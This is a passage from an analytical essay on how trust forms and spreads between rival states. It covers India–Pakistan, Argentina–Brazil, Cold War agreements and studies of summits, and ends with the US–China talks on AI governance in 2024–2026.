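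An Indian official said during the fighting that Delhi should have built on Lahore faster, because Sharif had no concession on Kashmir to show a skeptical army. Wheeler thinks such a concession might have tipped the balance in Sharif's favor, and Naik claimed that the secret talks were close to producing one. But secret progress could not help Sharif with generals who hardly knew of it. A public concession might have helped him, or it might have convinced the generals that pressure on India worked.

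Vajpayee never publicly accused Sharif of betraying him. He met Musharraf at Agra in July 2001, but after talks over two days they could not agree on a joint declaration. The nuclear measures agreed at Lahore were nevertheless still in place fifteen years later, according to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper. Those measures served both governments whoever led them, since neither wanted the other to mistake a missile test for an attack.

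### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had long competed for influence in South America, and each was developing nuclear technology that could have served a weapons program. In November 1985 their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, who had both recently taken over from military governments, met near the Iguazú Falls on the border. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy, which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, created a working group of officials from the two countries.

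In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported on shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, supposedly dug for a nuclear test. Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to tour the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which he knew had worried the Brazilians. The Wilson Center calls the invitation unprecedented. After Sarney's visit in July 1987, the presidents declared that they meant to end the secrecy around their nuclear programs. In April 1988 Alfonsín went to Brazil's Aramar research center at Iperó, and the two governments made the working group a permanent committee. A joint declaration from that year, published by the United Nations, describes Sarney's visit as a highly significant gesture.

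The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilian-Argentine summit yields nuclear power pact* reported that the summit was the presidents' fifth meeting in three years. The presidents also extended agreements on steel and biotechnology and cut tariffs on food and cars, so many people outside the nuclear agencies gained a stake in good relations.

Alfonsín left office in 1989 and Sarney in 1990. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, had not been part of this, but in 1991 they signed the agreement that created ABACC, a joint agency whose inspectors check nuclear material in both countries. It works alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the agency's 25th anniversary in 2016, both countries had changed presidents several times (MercoPress, 2016).

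The presidents' apparent success with personal diplomacy built on earlier efforts by military officials and physicists. Pereira (2017), in a dissertation on the rapprochement, found that military officials were already seeking dialogue between 1979 and 1982, despite mutual distrust. Physicists in both countries asked their governments for mutual nuclear controls in December 1983, before Sarney took office. South American soldiers had helped to begin the rapprochement, unlike the army in Pakistan, which opposed the opening to India.

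The presidents' friendship also did not remove all the grounds for suspicion. Pereira describes a parallel Brazilian nuclear program, run outside the declared one, as a liability in the relationship until 1988. She credits the joint institutions built between 1988 and 1991 with ending the remaining distrust.

The Argentine and Brazilian working group also had about six years to become an inspection agency, while the groups promised at Lahore had about ten weeks before India found Pakistani forces at Kargil. Argentina and Brazil had no territorial dispute comparable to Kashmir, so a president who opened a secret plant to his neighbor gave up some secrecy but did not risk losing a province.

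A rationalist can interpret the site visits as costly signals, because a government hiding a weapons program would have been more reluctant to let a rival president inside. A relational theorist can point out that Alfonsín thought of the invitation, and Sarney accepted it, after they had come to know each other. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015) is an oral history of the case that grew out of a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro. Such recollections help establish who proposed what, but they have the same weakness as the Cold War memoirs.

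### How a bond might spread

In a chapter of *Trusting Enemies*, Wheeler addresses what scholars call the aggregation problem, or how trust between leaders can become trust between states. The chapter is about security communities, which are groups of countries whose people no longer expect to fight one another. He argues that scholars cannot explain how former enemies form such communities without looking at trust between individuals. In van de Wetering's summary, leaders first bond and sign an agreement, and then trust becomes a habit and spreads to the public until nobody calculates the risk anymore. Wheeler also concluded from Lahore that the leaders need strong control of a united government during this process.

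Wheeler's example is the reconciliation of France and West Germany in the 1960s. Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship in January 1963, and the friendship survived Adenauer's departure from office that October. But by then the two countries had pooled their coal and steel industries for a decade, and both relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. Institutions and a common enemy could have produced much of the trust that Wheeler attributes to the leaders' bond.

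Yarhi-Milo objects that the chapter never really gets beyond pairs of leaders. Wheeler accepts that the problem is unsolved, calls a solution "the holy grail" of theorizing in the field, and says he and Holmes are working on it. Van de Wetering proposes looking at how leaders change the way officials and citizens talk about the other country. She notes that in January 1999, weeks before the Lahore summit, an Indian crowd gave Pakistan's cricket team a standing ovation after it won a match.

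Part of the difficulty is that leaders cannot easily pass on the evidence they gain by meeting. A president can tell his defense minister that he looked his rival in the eye and believed him, but the minister has only the president's word for it. Both the minister and the next president can read an inspection report for themselves. ABACC's inspectors give whoever is in office new evidence every year. Trust based on such evidence should therefore survive an election better than trust based on a leader's impression.

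The public may respond to visits, but only a little. *Does UNGA Matter?* (Patel 2023) describes a study of 86 visits abroad by 15 leaders. The political scientists Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush compared people in the host countries whom Gallup had polled just before a visit with people it polled just after. Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. This is some of the better evidence on what visits do, because the comparison removes most of the other differences between countries. But it measures approval of the visitor, which a successor might not inherit.

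### Why leaders who meet are different

Two cases are too few to show how often trust spreads, so researchers have also counted meetings between leaders. This method has a selection problem, because leaders choose when and whom to meet.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states, half of them calm and half tense. Each year 5% of the calm pairs and 25% of the tense pairs have a military dispute, whether or not their leaders meet. If leaders meet in 40 of the calm pairs and 10 of the tense ones, 9% of the pairs that met will have a dispute, compared with 21% of those that did not. A researcher comparing the two groups would think summits more than halve the risk. If leaders instead meet mainly in emergencies, in 10 calm pairs and 40 tense ones, the percentages swap and summits seem to cause disputes.

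Leaders' travel is far from random. *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly* (Moyer, Meisel and colleagues, 2025) introduces COLT, the first worldwide dataset of leaders' foreign trips, and finds that trade, economic development, conflict, shared membership in international organizations and type of government help explain who visits whom. Researchers can measure and adjust for these factors, but not for a leader's private hunch that his counterpart is ready to make a deal, which is probably a common reason for a summit between enemies.

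### Summits and wars

In *Summit Meetings*, Druckman and Wallensteen listed the meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, a little over a hundred. They counted any face-to-face meeting with a handshake, from three days at Tehran in 1943 to about ten minutes in Brisbane in 2014. They also counted the armed conflicts that either country was fighting each year, using a database that includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

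Only 19% of the meetings took place before the Cold War ended. After that, years with more summits also tended to have more wars, as the correlations below show. A correlation of 1 would mean that summits and wars rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The lagged rows compare summits with wars a year later.

| Correlation with number of summits, after the Cold War | Wars before the summits | Wars during | Wars after |
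|---|---|---|---|
| Russian wars | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Russian wars, lagged one year | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| American wars | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| American wars, lagged one year | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars lead to summits but summits do not reduce wars. They take the weaker lagged correlations as a hint that summits have a delayed benefit. That seems too hopeful, because a weaker correlation means only that the number of summits predicts the next year's wars less well, and the number of wars may not have fallen.

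The study is also a weak test of whether summits build trust. Druckman and Wallensteen did not measure trust, which they say is hard to do from records of events. The two countries never fought a war against each other in this period, so the wars in the study were against others. Even perfect trust between Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, who met eight times in 2010, would not have ended the American war in Afghanistan.

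Every American president from George H. W. Bush to Obama, the last president in the data, met his Russian counterparts often. Before Bush, only Reagan in his second term had done so. Druckman and Wallensteen infer that events drive summits more than personalities do. So frequent meetings became routine across presidencies, but trust did not carry over from one president to the next. Obama met Russian leaders 24 times in his first six years in office, and Russia annexed Crimea in the sixth.

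In *Official Visits and Conflict*, Kodila-Tedika and Khalifa (2021) studied visits and civil war, not war between states. They counted trips by American presidents and secretaries of state to other countries, and by foreign leaders to the United States, between 1960 and 2017. More visits were associated with more new civil conflicts, especially in democracies. They argue that a leader who concedes too much to Washington looks like its stooge, which gives his opponents a pretext to take up arms.

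They tried to deal with selection by using factors that should affect visits without directly affecting civil war, such as a country's distance from Washington, whether it uses English, and whether Britain once ruled it. British rule probably affected later civil wars in other ways, so the estimates are not very secure. One of their methods even linked visits by American presidents to less conflict in non-democracies. Still, the idea that a foreign friendship can weaken a leader's support at home fits the case of Sharif, whom Islamists and generals attacked for welcoming Vajpayee.

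### Similar leaders and surviving ones

Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by studying something that leaders do not choose for diplomatic reasons. In *Leader similarity and international conflict*, DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025) used a dataset of leaders' biographies to measure how alike two leaders were in background and life experience. They expected similar leaders to form stronger bonds and trust each other more. Among pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting from 1946 to 2004, those whose leaders had more in common were significantly less likely to have militarized disputes, from the mildest to the most severe.

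Leaders don't choose their early careers in order to get along with a foreign president decades later, so this result is less exposed to selection bias than a count of summits. Similar countries may still choose similar leaders, so DiLorenzo and Rooney adjusted for a range of other causes of conflict. If the result is right, it suggests that who holds office affects relations between states, and therefore that a change of leader can undo some of what a predecessor achieved. It does not show that the leaders bonded or even met, since two former soldiers might avoid a war because each found the other easier to predict.

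Malis and Smith found that foreign leaders who visited or hosted the American president had a 51–70% lower risk of losing office. For a leader with a 16% annual risk, that would mean a risk of 5–8%. If the visits caused the difference, a summit could make a bond between leaders last longer by keeping one of them in office.

They offer two explanations and think both are true. The first is selection, meaning that presidents prefer to meet leaders who will stay in power long enough to return the favor. The second is that a leader's opponents see a visit as a sign that the American government, with its large intelligence services, expects him to survive, and this deters them from challenging him. American presidents exchanged visits with Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua four times between 1967 and 1971. The visits stopped as his position weakened, although American aid continued until he fell in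 1979.

To separate the explanations, Malis and Smith adjusted for public signs of strength, such as economic growth, protests and the leader's age. Visits were also associated with a larger drop in the leader's risk of losing office where there had recently been unrest. They argue that if presidents were only selecting leaders who were likely to survive, the drop would be smaller there, since a leader's fate is harder to predict during unrest. But a cautious president might visit a troubled country only when he had very good private information that its leader would survive. Selection would then be strongest where there was unrest, and the visit would seem to protect a leader who was already safe.

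The result may not apply to rivals, because a friendly visit from an old enemy can make a leader look weak, while support from a superpower is valuable. Even American attention does not always keep a leader in office. Sharif met President Bill Clinton in Washington in July 1999 to end the Kargil fighting, and he was out of office three months later.

Researchers could design better tests by studying meetings held around summits that a group such as the G20 or APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, scheduled long in advance, as when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met around the APEC gathering in South Korea in 2025. Leaders can still decline to talk there, but the timing depends less on how well they are getting along. Researchers could also look at leaders who died suddenly in office, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on relations between the rivals. If trust rested on the leader, relations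 should get worse after the death, and if it had spread through the state, they should stay much the same.

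## When trust built on one issue carries over to another

A government that has come to trust a rival on one issue still has to decide how far to trust it on the next. If no trust carried over, years of honest dealing over fishing rights would not help in negotiating over missiles, but if all of it did, a rival could easily earn trust on fishing and exploit it on missiles. Rationalist and relational theories give different answers, and the evidence suggests that trust usually doesn't spread far from the issue where it began.

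### A motive that both issues share

On the rationalist view, a costly signal on one issue should change what a government expects of its rival on another only if it reveals a motive that also drives the rival's behavior there. In Kydd's model, states are either benign or hostile on every issue, but a real state could be benign on one and hostile on another.

Suppose a government's trust in its rival is 0.5 on issue A and 0.3 on issue B. The rival makes a costly gesture on A that a state benign on A would always make and a hostile one would make a quarter of the time. Trust on A rises to 0.8. If the government thinks the two issues are unrelated, its trust on B stays at 0.3.

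Now suppose it thinks that a rival that is benign on A has a 0.5 chance of being benign on B too, while one that is hostile on A has only a 0.1 chance. (With even odds on A, those figures give the starting trust of 0.3 on B.) Trust on B then rises to

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Trust on issue B rises by 0.12, which is the 0.3 rise on issue A multiplied by the 0.4 gap between the two chances. The table gives the rise on B for other links between the issues. It also gives the range of first steps on B that only a benign state would take under Kydd's payoffs.

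| What the rival does on A | Chance it is benign on B, if benign on A / if hostile on A | Trust on B afterward | Stakes that work on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the gesture | 0.3 / 0.3 (no link) | 0.30 | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| Makes the gesture | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.84 to 5.25 |
| Makes the gesture | 0.6 / 0 (closest possible link) | 0.48 | 0.96 to 24 |
| Fails to make it | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

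None of these figures reaches the 1/2 that a benign state needs before it will cooperate in a single exchange, so success on A doesn't produce cooperation on B by itself. But the range of workable first steps is nearly five times as wide at 0.42 as at 0.30, so a diplomat who cannot measure trust precisely is much more likely to propose a suitable one. The smallest workable step is also larger at 0.42. A first step worth 0.7 of the main exchange would be a good test of a rival at 0.30, but at 0.42 some hostile states would imitate it. A diplomat who has gained some trust from A should therefore open with a larger step on B.

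A rival that expects trust to carry over from A to B also has more to gain by faking goodwill on A. If hostile states made the gesture 60% of the time for that reason, trust would rise only to about 0.63 on A and 0.35 on B. A gesture is most informative about a second issue when the rival made it without considering that issue.

### Starting small

Kydd's advice to begin with a modest exchange and move on to a large one assumes that trust carries over completely. In his model a state has the same type in both rounds, so whatever it reveals in the first applies fully to the second. This assumption is reasonable if the exchanges differ only in size, as when two countries scrap 100 missiles each and then 1,000, but much less so if they start with student exchanges and then turn to missiles.

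The experiments on starting small share this assumption. In Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's model, the computer gave each subject one type for both rounds. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice for a fixed total of money and varied how much was at stake in each round. Pairs did best when most of the money was at stake in the second round. This is good evidence for starting small on one issue, but it doesn't show whether a small success on one issue helps with a large problem on another.

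### Trust that follows people or interests

On the relational view, trust can carry over between issues that share no common motive, because the same leaders handle both. A bond between two leaders should extend to any issue they settle themselves, and should end when either leaves office. George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, for example, dealt with each other on arms control, human rights and Afghanistan. Their relationship would have been little help to trade officials who had never met.

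Even on issues the leaders handle personally, the same trust in a counterpart's goodwill may justify cooperation on one issue but not on another. Suppose a leader is 95% sure of his counterpart's good intentions. He thinks there is a 90% chance that the counterpart's generals will carry out a missile agreement and a 50% chance that the legislature will pass a trade agreement. He should then be about 86% confident in the missile agreement and 48% confident in the trade agreement. In the stag hunt that required 67% confidence, he would cooperate on missiles and refuse on trade.

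Generalized trust covers every issue, but strictly speaking it does not carry over from one to another, because the rival's conduct on the first issue did not create it. A leader like Woodrow Wilson would have expected good faith on both issues from the start. The emotional beliefs Mercer describes should also spread widely, because they concern a state's lasting character. A government that feels its partner is honest has no reason to trust it only on tariffs.

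Trust as encapsulated interest is limited to the issue on which it formed, because it rests on the rival's wish to keep a particular kind of cooperation going. It can extend to other issues if the two states value their relationship as a whole, or if institutions link the issues, as Keohane proposed. But then a state keeps a fishing agreement, for example, because it fears losing a trade deal, and its honesty over trade is not evidence that it will be honest over fishing.

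### Separate reputations

International lawyers have often argued that states keep even inconvenient treaties because breaking one would damage their reputation for keeping any. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, dispute this because the same state often keeps some treaties much more reliably than others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. In their example, a teenager claims to be an expert programmer, is hired to build a website, and fails. An employer who has just met him might also decide not to let him look after the house. One who has known him for years, and has paid him for other work that he did well, would conclude only that he can't program.

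In one theory, the burden of keeping an agreement changes over time, and a state breaks the agreement when the burden outweighs the benefit. A recession may make a trade treaty harder to keep without affecting a pesticide treaty. The more a state values an agreement, the greater the burden it will bear before breaking it. Partners who see a state break one agreement should therefore doubt only its other agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that it values no more than the broken one.

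Downs and Jones's examples mostly concern the United States. UN officials knew that Washington was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills. Washington and the European Union quarreled over banana imports while they fought a war together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia. When a small group of Haitian security forces turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones think German officials would never have supposed that the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

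If a state breaks its least valuable agreements first, as Downs and Jones's theory holds, a partner learns most from seeing it keep an agreement that brings it little benefit when doing so has become difficult. This is awkward for confidence-building, because the partner learns little about the state's other agreements from one that benefits both sides greatly and that both happily keep. Kydd's theory also favors evidence from cooperation that requires sacrifice. But his hostile state behaves well on small matters and later cheats when the stakes are high, whereas a state in Downs and Jones's theory is most reliable where it has most to lose. Downs and Jones describe a government that means to keep its agreements as long as they benefit it, while Kydd describes one that may be hiding what it wants.

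Downs and Jones support their theory with logic and illustrations rather than a count of cases. They observe that scholars have recorded virtually no example of a state that broke an agreement in one area and lost its reputation in every other. This is suggestive, but most of their cases involve allies or routine treaties, where governments already know each other well. Downs and Jones make an exception for new states and new regimes, which have no separate record on each issue. Other states tend to test them on agreements of modest importance before risking anything large. Trust should then carry over most easily early in a relationship. This may partly explain why Americans read so much into Gorbachev's treatment of dissidents, since he had little other record to judge.

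### Habits of cooperation in the laboratory

People may also carry a habit of cooperating from one situation to the next without learning anything about each other's motives. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, tested this with pairs of students. In each of five rounds, each student chose a number from 1 to 7. Both earned more when the lower of their two numbers was high, and a student who chose the higher number paid a penalty for the difference. Like the stag hunters, they did best if both chose 7, but choosing it was risky. By the last round, nearly all the pairs were choosing 7.

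The same pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, again choosing numbers from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned $2.10, but a student who chose 1 against a partner's 7 earned $2.70 and left the partner with 90 cents. The students' opening choices varied greatly with their experience.

| What the pair had played before | Opened the seven-number dilemma with 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
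| The same prisoner's dilemma | 30% |
| The game in which both did best at 7 | 71% |

In the last group, 20 of the 24 students also guessed that their partner would choose 7. The effect faded as they played, but by the fifth round 38% were still choosing 7, compared with 10% of the pairs who had played the dilemma twice.

A rationalist who thinks only of types cannot easily explain this. In the opening game, everyone did best by matching a partner's 7, so choosing 7 revealed little about what a student would do once he could gain by cheating. Camerer and Knez think that the shared history helped each player guess what the other would do, and that these guesses helped them settle on cooperating, at least for a while.

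But the two games also had to look alike for cooperation to carry over. When Camerer and Knez offered the numbers 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same incentives, 50% of the students who had cooperated earlier opened with the most cooperative choice, compared with 42% of those who had already played the dilemma. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of what the students carried over was apparently an expectation about the number 7. If diplomats behave similarly, success on one issue will help less with an issue that looks quite different, and officials who want to build on an earlier agreement would benefit from reusing its procedures and meeting formats.

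*Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition* (Myung, 2009) also found that groups that coordinated better went on to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. Failure can carry over too. When Camerer and Knez used groups of three, 73% of students from groups that had reached the best outcome opened the dilemma with 7, compared with 22% from groups that had not. The groups had not all followed the same procedure, so the comparison is rough. The players in all these experiments were strangers with a few dollars at stake, and none had a reason to spend years pretending to be cooperative.

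### Conduct at home as evidence about conduct abroad

Domestic policy is an unusual source of transferred trust because it has so little in common with the foreign issues it bears on. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) argues that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their foreign policy does. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, a later article by McManus and her coauthors, *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, argues that domestic choices are often more useful than steps such as arms cuts for building trust between rivals, because they reveal something about a state's intentions without letting an untrustworthy rival exploit that state.

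A government can make a dramatic reform even when trust is low, as Gorbachev did when he released dissidents. For the reform to be a credible signal, a hostile government must dislike such reforms enough not to fake one.

A domestic reform exposes a state to less risk than an arms cut, but it is weaker evidence that the state can be trusted on arms control. In the earlier example, suppose that A is freedom at home and B is arms control. A reform so dramatic that it raised trust on A from 0.5 to certainty would raise trust on B only from 0.3 to 0.5, just enough for a benign state to cooperate. Rivals with very little trust may therefore have to begin with the safer domestic reforms and turn to arms control later, which is roughly the order in which Gorbachev acted.

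The reforms need not be liberal, as long as the rival or patron associates them with the foreign policy it wants. Officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew South Korea's elected government in May 1961. Park had past Communist ties, and an American intelligence estimate could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. Washington waited before supporting him. His government cracked down on Communists and pushed through economic reforms by decree, and in October the American ambassador wrote that the government "offers much hope." Park visited the White House the following month.

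The case shows that officials draw conclusions about foreign policy from domestic acts, but it is weaker evidence about rivals. South Korea depended on American aid and troops, and Washington badly wanted an anti-Communist government in Seoul, so American officials had reason to accept modest reassurance. The conclusions drawn from a domestic act also depend on who is judging it. A crackdown on Communists that reassured Americans in 1961 would have alarmed Moscow.

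### Two agreements from May 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972 that are useful to compare. On May 24, during the Moscow summit, Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed an agreement on space that, according to NASA, called for a system to let the two countries' spacecraft dock in orbit. On May 25, their navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was meant to stop dangerous maneuvers between ships and aircraft on the high seas and provided for a yearly review.

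An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in July 1975, and their crews shook hands. It was probably the most visible act of cooperation of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s. The working relationship behind it broke up quickly. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the flight, reports that NASA put Glynn Lunney, who had led the American side, in charge of cargoes for the Space Shuttle. That October, workers were moving the walls of the Apollo office in Houston.

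The United States and the Soviet Union renewed their space agreement in 1977 and discussed docking a Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station. Green, in *Space Cooperation Agreement renewed*, says that the worsening of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 became the biggest obstacle to cooperation. Ronald Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982, after Poland's Communist government imposed martial law. The goodwill from working together in space did not protect the next space project, let alone arms control.

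Science News, in *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces*, credits the 1975 flight with encouraging decades of collaboration. Engineers kept some of what they had learned, and the docking system that joined the Shuttle to Russia's Mir station in 1995 descended from the one used on that flight. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) says the recent political rapprochement had made possible projects that were unimaginable a few years before. On that account, better relations led to cooperation in space, as they had in 1972.

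*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, held in Washington in May 1973. The Soviet delegation arrived without its luggage, which an airline had failed to transfer. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, his American host, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev was delighted and told others how honest Weinel was. The review went well, and the two sides extended the agreement to merchant ships.

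A relational theorist can fairly cite this as a case where personal rapport helped an agreement get started. But the rapport rested on a false confession, which is another reason to doubt that people can judge honesty well in person. The agreement also did not depend on the two admirals for long, since their successors kept meeting every year.

In April 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations of the IncSea agreement against the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the IncSea review due in Moscow that May. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to complain and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans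 went, but declined the lavish social events. The Soviet officers were hurt, and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

This resembles Downs and Jones's idea of separate reputations, except that here a single armed service was asking for a reputation of its own, and the Americans partly granted it one. In 1983 John Lehman, secretary of the navy in a strongly anti-Soviet administration, said the agreement had "worked very well." Soviet crews had stopped practices that the Americans complained about, and American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

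That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, Winkler reports, the Soviet delegates worked hard to restore confidence. A member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the service apart from the rest of the armed forces.

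Trust at sea survived the collapse of trust elsewhere but did little to repair it. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the reviews became the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers used them to discuss other concerns. But the agreement applied only outside territorial waters, and its effects did not extend into them. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that were deliberately testing Soviet territorial claims in the Black Sea. The navies held another review in Moscow in 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), less than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

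The naval agreement probably lasted longer because each side gained from it every year and could check the other's conduct every day. If either side had broken it, it would have endangered its own sailors. Apollo–Soyuz was a single expensive event whose main value was political, so it was easy to give up when politics changed. The navies' cooperation may have needed only self-interest and regular checking, in which case there was little trust to carry over.

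The design of the 1972 agreement did carry over. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that a 1998 maritime safety agreement between the United States and China adopted many of the 1972 provisions, including annual consultations. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations.

### Whether betrayal spreads further than good faith

In the numerical example, a rival that fails to make the gesture on A loses more trust on B than it would have gained by making it. Trust on B falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after a failure and rises to 0.42 after a success. This asymmetry does not require any bias, because the government expected the gesture with a probability of 62.5%, and the less likely of two outcomes has to move the government's belief further.

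The same reasoning predicts that betrayal on one issue should damage trust on other issues most between friends, because they expect good faith. Between enemies, a generous act should affect trust on other issues more than another hostile act would, because it is unexpected. In practice, leaders who assume bad faith often explain away the generous act, so enemies may learn little from either.

Some betrayals damage trust on other issues because they reveal a state's general aim. When Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939, he broke his promise about Czechoslovakia and destroyed the credibility of his claim that he wanted only to unite Germans. British hopes about all his other demands had rested on that claim, and by the end of the month Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law article, argues that breaking security commitments in particular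 signals a threatening lack of restraint, because states have used such commitments since the Second World War to show restraint. If so, breaking an arms treaty would do more damage to trust on other issues than breaking a fisheries treaty.

A state may punish a betrayal in many areas without distrusting the offender in all of them. Downs and Jones suggest looking at where the injured state cuts back. It will withdraw where it is most exposed if it fears another betrayal, and where the offender will suffer most if its aim is coercion. Reagan let the space agreement lapse to punish Moscow over Poland, and probably no one had begun to doubt Soviet docking equipment. The nuclear measures that India and Pakistan agreed at Lahore also outlasted the fighting at Kargil.

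Two surveys in late 2016 tested how far ordinary people's distrust of a state that breaks one treaty extends to other treaties. About 1,100 Americans read that South Korea had either kept a treaty on prisoners of war or broken it by torturing captured North Korean agents. They then judged whether South Korea would keep a new treaty to protect historical artifacts in wartime. Those who read about the torture thought this was 23 percentage points less likely. The distrust was weaker when the new treaty was less closely related to the broken one. Among people who had read about the violation, confidence that South Korea would comply was 4.7 points higher for the artifacts treaty than for a new treaty on prisoners, and 10 points higher still for one on tariffs.

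The surveys don't show whether breaking an agreement affects trust on other issues more than keeping one does, because every respondent read about South Korea's record before judging it. People may also expect any country to keep a tariff treaty more reliably, however it has treated prisoners. The United States and South Korea are allies, so Americans may have been readier to forgive South Korea than they would a rival.

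In the matching survey, 1,000 South Koreans guessed what Americans would think after the same violation. They expected Americans to be about as distrustful over tariffs as over artifacts, but the Americans drew a sharp distinction between the two. If governments make the same mistake, the fear of losing trust on every issue may deter a state from violations even where the actual loss of trust would be small.

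## What the US–China talks on AI have shown so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2024, and in 2026 their presidents took up the subject at three summits. A hostile state would also have accepted nearly everything the two governments have agreed to, so on the rationalist view the talks should not have changed either side's estimate of the other by much. A relational theorist would find more evidence, but mostly in how Donald Trump and Xi Jinping treat each other, and neither leader attends the AI sessions.

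### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

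Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later.

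At the end of that visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue." The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

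Neither government then gave a date. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said on November 11 that the Americans would discuss the subject with the Chinese during the APEC summit in Shenzhen the following week. On November 24, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. It is unclear whether the session was held that month.

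Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. Trump told NBC that they thought "at least minimum guardrails" for AI would be good but "didn't get into the definition," as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails or the military.

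Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade will probably dominate. They have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. A broader AI agreement at the summit looks unlikely, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Steps that a hostile state would also take

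The table asks of each step so far whether a hostile state would have pooled with a benign one by taking it too.

| Step | What the governments committed themselves to | Would a hostile state have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchanging views | Yes. Talks cost little and may reveal the rival's plans |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no inspection | Almost certainly |
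| Beijing, May 2026 | Holding talks | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | More talks, and a channel for incidents that they did not define | Probably, since neither has to report anything in particular |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By American accounts, undefined guardrails and humans in military decisions | Probably, since neither can check |

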